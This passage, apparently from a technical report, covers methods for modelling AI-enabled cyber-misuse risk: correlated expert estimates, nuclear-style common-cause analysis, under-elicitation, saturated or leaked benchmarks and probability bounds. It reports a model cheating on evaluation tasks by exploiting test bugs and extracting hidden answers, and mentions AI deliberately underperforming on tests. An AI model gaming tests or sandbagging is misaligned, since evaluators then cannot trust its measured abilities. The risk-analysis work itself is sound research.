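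A seven-point verbal scale, from "very strong negative" to "very strong positive", has also worked well in experiments. The modeller subtracts 4 from the score and divides by 3, so a 5 becomes a correlation of 0.33 and a 6 becomes 0.67. The method is crude, but it may be precise enough for a model in which the experts disagree about some quantities by a factor of three.

Training and feedback seem to help experts estimate correlations, and averaging several experts' estimates tends to reduce the error. If each expert's set of correlations is consistent, the average is also consistent.

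The flood study by Rongen and colleagues is more encouraging. Seven specialists estimated how closely peak flows in ten tributaries of the river Meuse are related, using software that showed them what a given correlation looks like. They finished within half an hour. The researchers compared the answers with 106 recorded flood peaks, for the nine tributaries with enough data, and scored the match from 0 to 1. The experts scored between 0.17 and 0.44, while only 5% of randomly generated networks scored above 0.15. An average of the experts' correlations also scored 0.44. Only two of the seven passed a comparable test on their estimates for single rivers, although the two tests use different scoring rules. One of the worst at estimating single rivers was second best at estimating the correlations.

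Estimating correlations is harder for a ransomware expert than for a hydrologist. Hydrologists have seen many floods and know which rivers get the same rain, so they can learn how the flows are related. That is dependence between events, but a misuse model needs the dependence between errors in estimates, and no one has a record of many past AI risk models with the true values for comparison. The flood study is good evidence that experts can express what they know about dependence with suitable tools, but it gives little reason to think that cybersecurity experts know these correlations.

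### Would it be better to ask for the total?

Murray and colleagues mention copulas but leave them out of their cyber models to keep the models simple. This is a reasonable choice if the experts would estimate the correlations badly. If the true correlation in the example with three lognormal factors is 0.2, assuming independence makes the mean too low by a factor of 1.8, while using an expert estimate of 0.7 makes it too high by a factor of about 4.5. Asking experts about correlations also takes time and attention away from estimating the factors themselves.

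If two factors share a source of error that affects both in the same direction, a correlation of zero is almost certainly too low. A modest correlation for all pairs, such as 0.2 or 0.3, is likely to be closer to the truth and adds no work for the experts. The modeller can then try several values to see how much the results change.

A more basic objection is that the model leaves out factors that could each change the total more than a correlation would. Very profitable attacks will attract more criminals and push companies to improve their defences, and governments may step in. Attackers may run out of easy targets. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software, though they may be slow to install the fixes. On this view, it's better to show experts everything known about an AI system and ask them directly how much harm it will cause, because they can take all of this into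 account and use evidence other than benchmark scores.

Murray and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that breaking a broad question into specific steps will miss some routes that experts would have allowed for in a broad judgement. Detailed questions can also hide disagreement. Experts who agree on every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps fit together, which the modeller has already decided for them.

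One reason to ask detailed questions is that experts asked for a total may be imagining different attackers, victims and methods. Narrower questions make it easier to tell real disagreement from misunderstanding. A single total also doesn't show which attack step contributes most to the risk, so it does little to help defenders decide what to fix. Experts who estimate a total also have to combine the steps in their heads. Werner and colleagues report that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things all happen, which is what a multi-step attack requires.

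A modeller could find out where the two approaches differ by asking the same experts to estimate both the individual factors and the total, and getting their estimate of the total before showing them the model's result. Correlation doesn't change the median of a product of lognormal factors, so if the experts' median for the total is far from the model's, the model probably omits something, such as defenders' reactions. If the medians agree but the experts' range is wider, missing correlation is a plausible reason.

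In the second case, the modeller can work out the correlation from the total, a technique called probabilistic inversion. Suppose the model multiplies three lognormal factors with log standard deviations of 1, and the experts think there is a 5% chance that harm will exceed 40 times its median. The logarithm of harm then has a standard deviation of ln(40)/1.645 = 2.24 and a variance of about 5. If every pair of factors has the same correlation r on the log scale, this variance equals 3 + 6r, so r is about 0.34. The experts answer one question about the total instead of three about pairs of factors, or instead of 45 in a model with ten factors. But many different sets of correlations would fit the same total, and the estimate will also reflect anything the experts considered that the model left out.

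None of this shows which approach is more accurate. To test that, researchers could randomly assign experts to answer detailed questions or to estimate totals directly, for outcomes that will be known within about a year, such as the number of reported ransomware attacks on small firms in each of 20 countries. They would then run the model with and without correlations and score all three sets of forecasts. If the direct forecasts did best, the model's omissions would be the bigger problem. If adding correlations clearly improved the model's score, they would be worth including. The test would have to run for several years, because an unexpected jump in AI ability would affect all 20 countries at once.

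Murray and colleagues hope to do something similar by registering predictions before other researchers measure how much AI helps people with cyber tasks. One of their ransomware models also predicts that attacks per group will rise substantially once AI can solve every BountyBench task, and they think companies that track cybercrime would notice a rise that large. But AI and crime are both changing quickly, so it would be hard to attribute the rise to a particular level of AI ability.

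## Analysing faults that affect every estimate at once

Some shared errors come from a single fault that the modeller can name. If testers give an AI system poor tools or too little time, it will probably score too low on every benchmark, and experts who rely on those scores will underestimate every risk factor. Nuclear engineers use common-cause analysis to study single faults that disable several safeguards at once, and a misuse modeller can adapt this method.

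### Common-cause analysis in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have several pumps or generators for the same job, so the plant stays safe if one fails. But a faulty batch of parts or a mistake in a maintenance procedure can stop all of them. Engineers therefore sort equipment into groups that could fail for the same reason, then estimate what share of failures affects the whole group.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook for risk analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (revised December 2025), lists the features that can link components: operating conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. No official rule sets how similar two components must be to be grouped, so plant modellers rely largely on judgement. The NRC suggests that components usually belong in one group if analysts estimate their failure rates from the same data.

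The simplest calculation uses the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that disable the whole group. If each of two safeguards fails with probability Q, then

P(both fail) = ((1 − β) × Q)² + β × Q

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company uses a filter to block harmful requests and a monitor to flag suspicious accounts. Each misses 1% of attackers, and a tenth of those misses have a shared cause, such as disguised wording that the language model behind both fails to recognise. Both safeguards then miss 0.009² + 0.001 ≈ 0.11% of attackers, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. The squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the last term covers the shared fault.

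A third safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, since all three would still fail together 0.10% of the time. This is partly because the beta factor assumes that every shared fault disables the whole group. A more detailed method adds a second number, γ, for the chance that a fault shared by two components also affects a third. If γ is 50%, the three safeguards fail together 0.05% of the time. The NRC's plant models use alpha factors, which analysts calculate directly from records by counting how many failure events involved one component, two components and so on. The NRC still considers the beta factor useful where data are scarce, as they are for AI misuse.

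### What carries over to misuse models

In a misuse model, the "components" can be estimates as well as safeguards, and an estimate fails when it is badly wrong. The modeller can use the table of sources to group factors and scenarios that share a benchmark, a testing team or a set of testing tools.

Tests that use different benchmarks can still rely on the same component. In 1998, at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee, the packing used to seal pumps failed in both a motor-driven pump and a turbine-driven one. The plant had two kinds of pump partly to keep them from failing at the same time. Similarly, testers might run Cybench and BountyBench with the same software that lets the AI use a computer, and a bug in that software would lower both scores.

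The NRC also tells its analysts to look at the lapse behind a failure instead of the part that broke, because poor maintenance can break the next pump in a different way. A misuse modeller should therefore list "rushed testing" as a fault, not just "time limit too short on BountyBench", because a rushed team might have given the AI enough time on Cybench but forgotten a tool it needed.

Finding that a second component works doesn't rule out a shared fault. In the example with two safeguards, if one has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is only about 11%, so the other will usually pass a check. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (Mosleh, Coyne and colleagues, 2018) explains the principles behind the NRC's approach, under which analysts don't lower their estimate of the risk from a past lapse just because the second component passed. Someone checking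 whether a benchmark score is right can give more weight to a passed check, provided that the check could have revealed the fault. Rerunning Cybench with the same faulty software would not reveal it.

The NRC mostly models shared faults within one system of one reactor, because its records are organised that way and larger groups would be too complex for the usual methods. It acknowledges that leaving out faults shared across systems can understate the risk. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, it found that about 10% involved similar components in different reactors. Until it has better data, its analysts multiply the usual common-cause parameters by 0.1 when they apply them across reactors.

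This limits how much misuse modellers can borrow from nuclear practice. It is weakest on the faults they care about most, those that affect many scenarios. They also have no record of past testing failures from which to calculate β, so they can copy the procedure but will have to estimate the numbers themselves.

### Under-elicitation

SaferAI's models assume that the test results they use are accurate. But a test may bring out less ability than an AI has, which is called under-elicitation. Murray and colleagues expect that including this risk would create a "massive common cause" of underestimated risk across all their models. They think the estimated probability of under-elicitation would influence the results more than any other parameter.

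An invented case shows when this is true. Suppose that each of nine scenarios has an expected loss of 1 if the tests were accurate and 4 if the AI was under-elicited, and that the probability of under-elicitation is 0.2. Each scenario's expected loss is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, so the expected total is 14.4. This is the same whether one fault affects all nine scenarios or each has its own separate fault, but the chances of particular totals are very different:

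| Total loss | One shared fault | Nine separate faults |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 9 | 80% | 13% |
| At least 18 | 20% | 26% |
| At least 27 | 20% | 0.3% |
| 36 | 20% | 0.00005% |

With separate faults, a loss of 36 has a probability of 0.2⁹, less than one in a million. The shared fault raises that probability to one in five, but it also makes the lowest total much more likely.

Under-elicitation can matter even if it is only partly shared. If a tenth of it were shared (a beta factor of 0.1), the chance of losing 36 would still be about 2%, roughly 39,000 times the figure for separate faults.

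To see whether under-elicitation dominates, suppose that each scenario also has independent uncertainty, with a standard deviation equal to that scenario's expected loss. Uncertainty about elicitation accounts for only 26% of the variance in a single scenario, but 76% of the variance in the total of all nine, because the independent errors partly cancel when added together and the shared error doesn't. If under-elicitation multiplied losses by 1.5 instead of 4, uncertainty about it would account for only 22% of the total's variance.

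Murray and colleagues' claim is therefore plausible for a large set of scenarios, but only if under-elicitation changes the losses a lot. Other uncertainties that affect all nine scenarios, such as how well benchmark skills carry over to real networks, could matter as much.

The expected total also stays at 14.4 only if the model draws under-elicitation once per scenario and applies it to every risk factor in that scenario. Suppose the loss rises to 4 because two risk factors both double. If the simulation draws under-elicitation separately for each factor, the scenario's expected loss is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 instead of 1.6, and the expected total falls to about 13. Leaving out under-elicitation altogether gives an expected total of 9.

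The modeller can roughly gauge the size of the effect from how scores change with more effort. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, has a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower, on which an attack takes seven steps. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists the best average results at two limits on how many tokens (short pieces of text) the AI may process. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 0.1 steps with 10 million tokens and 1.4 with 100 million. A tester who stopped at the lower limit would have concluded that the AI could barely begin the attack.

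These numbers can't be used directly as a multiplier for harm, since a criminal would also have to pay for the extra computation. More effort also may not help if the AI deliberately performs below its ability. Murray and colleagues count this as another possible cause of under-elicitation. It could affect several tests at once, even if they have nothing else in common.

A modeller who adds a node for under-elicitation should check that the experts' ranges don't already include that doubt, as with the node for real-world ability. Some of the NRC's plant models have a similar double-counting problem because they put the same generator in several overlapping groups, which can overstate the risk.

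### How much a scoring rule can change a result

The rules for scoring a test can matter as much as the effort put into it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

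| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the highest figure is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably.

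SaferAI doesn't use time horizons, but an invented example shows how such a change would affect a misuse model. Suppose experts think that each doubling of the time horizon raises both the number of criminal groups and their chance of success by 10%. Going from 11.3 to 71 hours would then multiply the expected harm by 1.7, and going to 270 hours would multiply it by 2.4. Because one decision about scoring changes both factors, the modeller should pick one of the three time horizons in each draw and use it for every factor.

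It isn't obvious how a cyber risk model should count an attempt in which the AI cheats by breaking into its test environment. Counting it as a failure ignores evidence of some hacking skill, but counting it as a success credits the AI with solving a task it may not be able to solve. METR thinks that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect how often an AI cheats, so testers who use the same prompts for several benchmarks may distort all the scores in the same way.

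METR concluded from other evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best systems of the time. This evidence included the long-term trend in AI ability and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions. A table of sources would need a separate column for the developer.

### Benchmarks at their ceiling

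A benchmark is saturated when the best AI systems score close to the maximum. Murray and colleagues accepted only unsaturated benchmarks, because saturated ones can't be used to tell strong systems apart. In their late-2025 analysis, the best AI was only about halfway up Cybench's difficulty ranking. Anthropic declared the benchmark "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" when it released Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Mythos Preview has since solved every Cybench task on its first attempt, according to the website AI World.

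Cybench would therefore no longer pass SaferAI's test. The five factors in the ransomware model that depend on Cybench now stay at their highest estimated level, however much AI improves. The other five depend on the outdated BountyBench score. Both problems tend to make the estimated risk too low.

Saturation also makes comparisons between AI systems misleading. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics have answered Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview by pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does equally well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Equal scores near the top of a benchmark's range are weak evidence of equal ability, though they are good evidence in the middle of the range.

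The modeller should read a perfect score as meaning "at least this capable". If the risk model has a node for real-world ability, the modeller should spread the probability over the top level and one or more levels above it. No task in the benchmark represents these higher levels, so the modeller has to define them another way before experts can estimate their risk factors.

Replacing Cybench would be more work, because the experts' estimates refer to particular Cybench tasks. Five factors at five levels of ability would require 25 new estimates from each expert for every round. The new benchmark might soon be saturated too. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

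### Leaked test tasks

An AI can also score highly on a benchmark because its training data contained the tasks or their solutions. Such leaks make the AI look more capable than it is, so they usually lead a modeller to overestimate the risk. A leaked benchmark affects every factor that depends on it, and developers who collect training data from the public internet may take in several benchmarks at once.

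One way to check whether benchmark tasks leaked into an AI's training data is to compare its scores on tasks published before and after that data ends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI solves 60% of the older tasks and 35% of equally difficult newer ones. The modeller should then use 35% for every factor based on that benchmark. If the newer tasks are harder, some of the gap is due to difficulty rather than leaks.

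Leaks and under-elicitation can offset each other. If a leak adds 15 percentage points to a score and a short time limit takes away 15, the score will be about right. A modeller who corrects only the leak will make the estimate worse.

Progress in one test run can also carry over to another. In a RAND study described below, one AI model used the progress a different model had already made in breaking into the same system. The researchers see this as a sign that AI could exploit systems whose owners haven't cleaned up after an earlier attack. But testers also need to restore the system after each run, or later models' scores will reflect work done by earlier ones.

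### Evidence with different weaknesses

The remedy is to add evidence that doesn't have the same faults. In the example with nine scenarios, suppose a second kind of test would show higher ability than the benchmarks 70% of the time if the AI was under-elicited, and 10% of the time if it wasn't. If the second test's results match the benchmarks, the chance of under-elicitation falls from 20% to 8%, and the expected total loss falls from 14.4 to 11.1. If it shows higher ability, the chance rises to 64% and the expected total loss to 26.2. A test with exactly the same weakness as the benchmarks would leave the chance at 20%.

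A randomised trial with human participants can measure how much AI helps people, which a benchmark can't do directly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three simulated multi-step attacks, and half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

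The trial found little clear evidence that AI helped people complete an attack. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for participants with a technical background. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant, nor were the differences in speed. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. AI helped novices most with the first questions, which may mean it mainly helped them get started.

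This result doesn't show that there was no uplift. If each group had 40 novices and about half succeeded (invented figures), the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 percentage points, so an 18-point effect could easily fail to reach significance. A misuse modeller also needs the completion rate without AI, because the risk equation multiplies ratios. An 18-point rise from 10% to 28% nearly triples the chance of success, but one from 60% to 78% multiplies it by only 1.3.

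The trial may also have understated what AI can do for criminals. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. Someone using a model without restrictions on such requests wouldn't lose time to refusals.

The follow-up study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) showed how quickly the results went out of date. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets an AI model run commands on a computer, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process stopped responding. Participants in the earlier trial had used AI as a chatbot and had eight hours for the harder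 challenges.

The follow-up shows that a modeller who used the trial to lower risk estimates for the AI of 2026 would be making much the same mistake as one who used an outdated benchmark score. But it wasn't a second trial. No novices took part, so it doesn't show how many would manage to install Claude Code or persist with an attack.

Tests on simulated networks show whether an AI can carry out a whole attack, so the modeller has to guess less about how separate skills combine. The Cooling Tower results show that these tests can still under-elicit an AI's abilities. Many of the networks also have no defenders who respond to the attack, and Sperisen and colleagues think AI may soon saturate networks of this kind.

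Incident reports avoid the testers' mistakes because criminals choose their own tools and how much effort to put in. But Murray and colleagues consider reports involving AI too scarce for robust estimates, and existing reports may reveal little about newer AI systems. Victims also leave many attacks unreported. The baseline relies on incident reports too, so the effect of this underreporting may partly cancel out when uplift is calculated, unless AI changes how often victims notice or report attacks.

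The table marks the faults that can affect each kind of evidence:

| Fault | Benchmarks | Human trial | Simulated networks | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor tools or too little effort | × | × | × | |
| Leaked tasks | × | If published | If published | |
| Too easy or too hard to show a difference | × | × | × | |
| No active defenders | × | × | Often | |
| No human attackers | × | | × | |
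| Older AI systems | × | × | × | × |
| Unreported attacks | | | | × |

Human trials, simulated networks and benchmarks can share the same faults. If the same team runs all three with the same tools and time limits, their agreement does little to rule out under-elicitation. A modeller could learn more from a small test by a different team, with a larger budget and a newer AI system.

Most of the testing faults hide an AI's ability, but the lack of active defenders makes attacks look easier than they are. Fixing only the faults that hide ability could therefore leave the estimated risk too high. Testing against defenders who can also use AI would address this, but Sperisen and colleagues warn that such tests are much more expensive and that the results depend on how skilled the defenders are.

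## Checking how far the result depends on the assumed dependence

Modellers rarely know how strongly the errors in their estimates are correlated, but they can check whether it matters. If a company would make the same decision at any plausible correlation, nobody needs a better estimate of it. The simplest check can be done on a pocket calculator, without choosing a value for the correlation.

### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

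Suppose an attack has three necessary steps, which attackers complete 90%, 80% and 70% of the time (invented numbers). If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 50.4% of the time. The success rate is lowest if no attack would fail at more than one step. In that case, 10% of attacks fail at the first step, 20% at the second and 30% at the third, which leaves 40% that succeed. The success rate is highest, at 70%, if every attack that would fail at an easier step would also fail at the hardest one. Any other dependence between the steps gives a success rate between 40% and 70%.

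Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. For n necessary steps they are

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

and for n alternative routes, of which the attacker needs only one,

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one works) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

The formulas use the success rate of each step on its own. If experts estimated each step assuming that all earlier steps succeeded, the product of their answers already includes the dependence between events. The bounds are more useful when the rates come from separate sources, such as one survey about break-ins and another about encryption.

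They are narrow only for short chains of likely steps:

| Steps | Chance of each | Lower bound | If independent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The lower bound falls to zero once the chances of failure add up to 100%. In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, the chances of failure at collection, command and control, encryption, discovery and exfiltration add up to 70%, and the harder steps take the total well past 100%. If these were standalone rates, the bounds would run from zero to the chance of succeeding at the hardest step, a range too wide to help decide whether 6.4% is too low.

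The modeller can narrow the range with fairly weak knowledge. If success at earlier steps never makes a later step less likely, the lower bound rises to the product, and the range in the first example becomes 50.4% to 70%. For two events, a modeller can also enter a range of correlations. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues use the formula

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + r × √(P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B)))

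where r is the correlation between the events. In their example, one event has a probability of 0.2 to 0.3, the other 0.45 to 0.5, and r lies between −0.2 and 0.4. The chance that both happen is then between 0.05 and 0.24, whereas without any limit on r it could be anything from 0 to 0.3.

The probabilities of two events limit how strongly they can be correlated. For example, events with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 can't have a correlation below −0.33 or above 0.76, and entering −1 into the formula gives a negative probability. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues therefore return the nearest Fréchet bound when someone enters an impossible correlation.

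The lower bound is also useful in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. If the conclusion needs three claims to be true and the doubts about them are 10%, 20% and 30%, these add up to 60%, so confidence in the conclusion is at least 40%. Murray and colleagues mention two known difficulties with quantifying safety cases. Simple ways of combining confidence often assume independence without good reason, and high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim.

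The doubts about the individual claims add up to an upper limit on the doubt about the conclusion, however the claims depend on each other. With ten claims, guaranteeing 95% confidence in the conclusion this way requires an average doubt of at most 0.5% per claim. Assuming independence would raise that confidence only to 95.1%, so the assumption hardly matters at that level. The result depends much more on whether the ten doubts are really that small, and a shared mistake could make all of them too low.

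A modeller can also bound the effect of dependence between estimates. In the earlier three-step attack, where each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, the average chance of success is highest, at 0.26, if the three values always rise and fall together, and lowest, at 0.08, if every draw mixes high and low values. For the three lognormal factors with log standard deviations of 1, the mean can be anywhere from 1 to 90 times the product of the medians. If the modeller can rule out errors that offset each other, independence gives the lower limit, and the ranges narrow to 0.125–0.26 for the attack and 4.5–90 for the lognormal factors. The lognormal range is still too wide for most decisions.

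### When the distributions are uncertain too

These calculations assume that each factor's distribution is known. SaferAI fits a beta or PERT curve to each expert's answers, but an expert who gives a best guess and a range hasn't specified the curve's shape. With probability bounds analysis, the modeller doesn't have to choose a shape and instead draws two curves, a lower and an upper limit on the chance that the factor is at or below each value. The area between them, called a probability box or p-box, contains every distribution that fits what is known.

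Iskandar (2021), in *Probability Bound Analysis*, gives formulas for p-boxes based on simple facts such as the minimum, maximum, median or mean. Suppose the number of criminal groups is between 5 and 40 (all numbers here are invented), and the modeller wants the chance that there are more than 30:

| What the modeller knows | Chance of more than 30 groups |
|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum only | 0 to 100% |
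| Also that the median is 10 | 0 to 50% |
| Instead, that the mean is 12 | 0 to 28% |
| Mean of 12 and standard deviation of 5 | 0 to 7% |

The 2021 method assumes that the factors are independent. Iskandar's 2026 paper drops that assumption. The calculation has four stages:

1. Cut each factor's probability scale into slices, for example 20 slices of 5% each. In a p-box, each slice corresponds to a range of possible values.
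2. Form every combination of one slice per factor.
3. Find the lowest and highest result the model can give within each combination.
4. Assign a probability to each combination and add them up to get a p-box for the result.

The assumed dependence affects only the fourth stage, which assigns a probability to each combination of slices. Under independence, that probability is the product of the slices' probabilities. If the modeller can defend a particular copula, they calculate the probabilities from it. If not, the computer searches for the assignment of probabilities that makes a given result most likely, then for the one that makes it least likely. The only constraint is that the probabilities of all combinations containing a given slice must add up to 5%.

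Trying a few correlations can't replace this search. In an invented example, two factors each multiply harm by 1, 2 or 4, with equal chances. Harm at least quadruples with probability 2/3 whether the factors are independent or always move together. But if one is high exactly when the other is low, harm always quadruples. Perfect positive correlation gives the highest possible mean, but it doesn't always give the highest chance of exceeding a threshold. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues note that the p-box for unknown dependence between two estimates is wider than the range from a set of Gaussian copulas, because it also allows for every other copula.

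Iskandar's example is a decision about importing animals. Inspectors test 10 animals from a herd. If they miss an infection, there may be a costly outbreak, and if they detect one, the herd is destroyed. The infection rate and the cost of an outbreak are p-boxes. The test's sensitivity (how often it detects a sick animal) and specificity (how often it clears a healthy one) have ordinary distributions. Iskandar ran eleven versions with different assumptions about dependence. These five show the pattern:

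| Assumption | Range for the median loss (millions) | Chance that the loss exceeds 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.31 to 2.91 | 0 to 47.7% |
| Gaussian copula for infection rate and outbreak cost | 0.31 to 2.86 | 0 to 46.4% |
| Unknown dependence between infection rate and outbreak cost | 0.31 to 3.02 | 0 to 50.2% |
| Unknown dependence between sensitivity and specificity | 0.31 to 2.94 | 0 to 47.5% |
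| Unknown dependence between the two pairs | 0.31 to 3.08 | 0 to 52.5% |

Iskandar concludes that dependence materially affected the results. The effect looks modest compared with the width of the ranges, since even under independence the chance of a large loss could be anything from 0 to 47.7%. Most of the uncertainty here comes from the vague p-boxes, so better data on infection rates and outbreak costs would help more than better knowledge of the correlations.

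Some of the differences are also too small to interpret. The fourth row has a lower maximum than the first, which is impossible because "unknown dependence" includes independence. The calculation must therefore have a numerical error of at least a few tenths of a percentage point. None of the eleven versions treats all the dependence as unknown at once, so 52.5% isn't the limit for someone who knows nothing about it.

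The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of factors. Four factors with 20 slices each form 160,000 combinations, and the roughly eight uncertain quantities in SaferAI's ransomware model would form about 26 billion. Using five slices each would reduce that to about 390,000 but would widen the bounds. The third stage would be easy for a misuse model because harm rises with every factor in the equation, so the lowest and highest results in a combination are always at the ends of the ranges.

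A decision-maker who gets a range instead of a single number needs a rule for choosing between options. Under one rule that Iskandar describes, they prefer an option only if its worst expected outcome is better than the other option's best. This can be too strict when the same uncertainty affects both options. Suppose expected harm is between $100 million and $400 million without a safeguard and between $50 million and $200 million with it. The ranges overlap, so the rule favours neither option. But if the safeguard halves the harm under every possible form of dependence, it is clearly better. The modeller should therefore compare the options under each assumption about dependence separately.

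### Changing one input and rerunning the model

A modeller can also change one input, rerun the model and see how much the result changes. The easiest input to change is the correlation. Every run should use the same random numbers, or differences due to chance may hide the correlation's effect.

It's often better to start from the decision and find the correlation at which it would change. In the example with three lognormal factors, a company that would delay a release if the mean exceeded 15 times the product of the medians would change its decision at a correlation of about 0.4. Experts then only have to judge whether the true correlation is above or below 0.4, which is easier than estimating it.

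Removing one expert at a time shows whether the result relies on one person. In the earlier invented panel with one enthusiastic expert among nine, removing that expert lowers the average uplift from 9.9 to 1, while removing any other expert raises it to 11. Readers then know whose reasons to examine, although the test doesn't show who is right.

Removing individual forecasters can't reveal a mistake that nearly all of them make. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial, which measured how many novices could complete three core laboratory tasks with internet access alone or with language models as well. The median forecasts were 12% with the internet alone and 27% with language models. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference between them wasn't statistically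 significant. Most forecasts were too high for both groups, so dropping any one forecaster would have changed the medians little.

Removing a whole group of similar experts is more informative. In this trial, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) generally came closer to the result than the experts, and virologists did particularly badly. Their median forecasts were 30% and 40%. If the estimates had jumped when the virologists were left out, a modeller would have known that the choice of profession mattered, but not which profession to trust.

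The equivalent check for benchmarks is to replace one with another. Murray and colleagues took AI systems with known scores on both Cybench and BountyBench and had their simulated experts estimate uplift from each benchmark separately. The two estimates were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other, or within 5.73% in relative terms. Murray and colleagues conclude that the simulated experts are "internally consistent".

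That's a fair description, but the check doesn't independently confirm the estimates, because the same language model answered both times. If it underestimates how much AI helps criminals, it will do so whichever benchmark it sees. It would also pass the check if it largely ignored the scores and stayed close to the baseline. To rule this out, the modeller has to show that the estimates change when the language model is given scores for a much weaker or stronger AI. In a separate check, Murray and colleagues found that estimated uplift tended to rise with the difficulty of the Cybench tasks.

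Small differences can also compound. The ransomware model multiplies five BountyBench factors together, so if replacing the benchmark raised each of them by 5.73%, the estimated harm would rise by 32%. The modeller should therefore compare the final results as well as the separate estimates.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) varied the inputs to simulated panels more systematically. (Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyber report.) Each panel of five roles, all played by one language model, predicted how well an AI system would do on a cyber benchmark, given other systems' results. The researchers repeated the task with the AI systems' names hidden, with the benchmark description hidden, and with both hidden.

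The correlation between the simulated experts' predicted scores and the actual scores on Cybench was −0.22 when the names of the AI systems and the description of the benchmark were hidden, and 0.97 when both were visible. Most of the improvement came from the names, and the description alone made little difference, so the simulated experts evidently relied on prior information about each system. If a risk model uses such experts' estimates for a named AI system, the system's reputation is a shared input to every factor, and replacing the benchmark won't reveal that.

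Lorenz and Fritz also found that a question's wording can be a shared input. When they repeated a human panel's ransomware study with simulated experts, one set of estimates differed systematically from the human ones. The experts' written reasons showed that the question did not make clear what they should assume. After the researchers clarified it, the estimates became consistent. A modeller who reruns the calculations without revisiting the questions would miss this kind of error.

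### Which factors matter most

Sensitivity indices measure how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty in the result. SaferAI uses one called Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the distribution of harm changes, on average, once a factor's value is known:

δ = ½ × E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | X)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the distribution of harm and f(y | X) is its distribution when factor X has a known value. The integral adds up the gaps between the two curves, and E averages this over the possible values of X. The index is 0 if knowing X wouldn't change the distribution of harm, and it can't exceed 1.

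Suppose harm is the product of two factors, each equally likely to be 1 or 2. If they are independent, harm is 1, 2 or 4 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Learning that one factor is 1 changes these to 50%, 50% and 0%. The changes add up to 0.5, and delta is half of that, 0.25, for each factor. If the two factors always have the same value, delta is 0.5 for both. It would also be 0.5 for a third factor that always matched them but had no effect on harm, because delta measures how much a factor reveals about harm, whether or not the factor affects it.

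Murray and colleagues found that none of the four main factors could explain the spread of total risk alone, and they take this to mean that all four contribute similarly. The finding isn't surprising, because a single factor is unlikely to explain everything when a model multiplies several uncertain ones. Each draw also uses a single expert's answers, so a high number of criminal groups suggests that the expert expects a lot from AI, which gives information about the other factors too. This could make the four deltas more similar than the factors' separate contributions are.

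SaferAI uses a different method to explain the uplift. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a total among contributors. The modeller changes the factors from their baseline values to their values with AI, one after another, and records how much each change adds. The factor's Shapley value is the average of its additions over all possible orders. Murray and colleagues apply this to the logarithm of harm. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the order makes no difference, and each factor's value is simply

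log(mean with AI / baseline mean)

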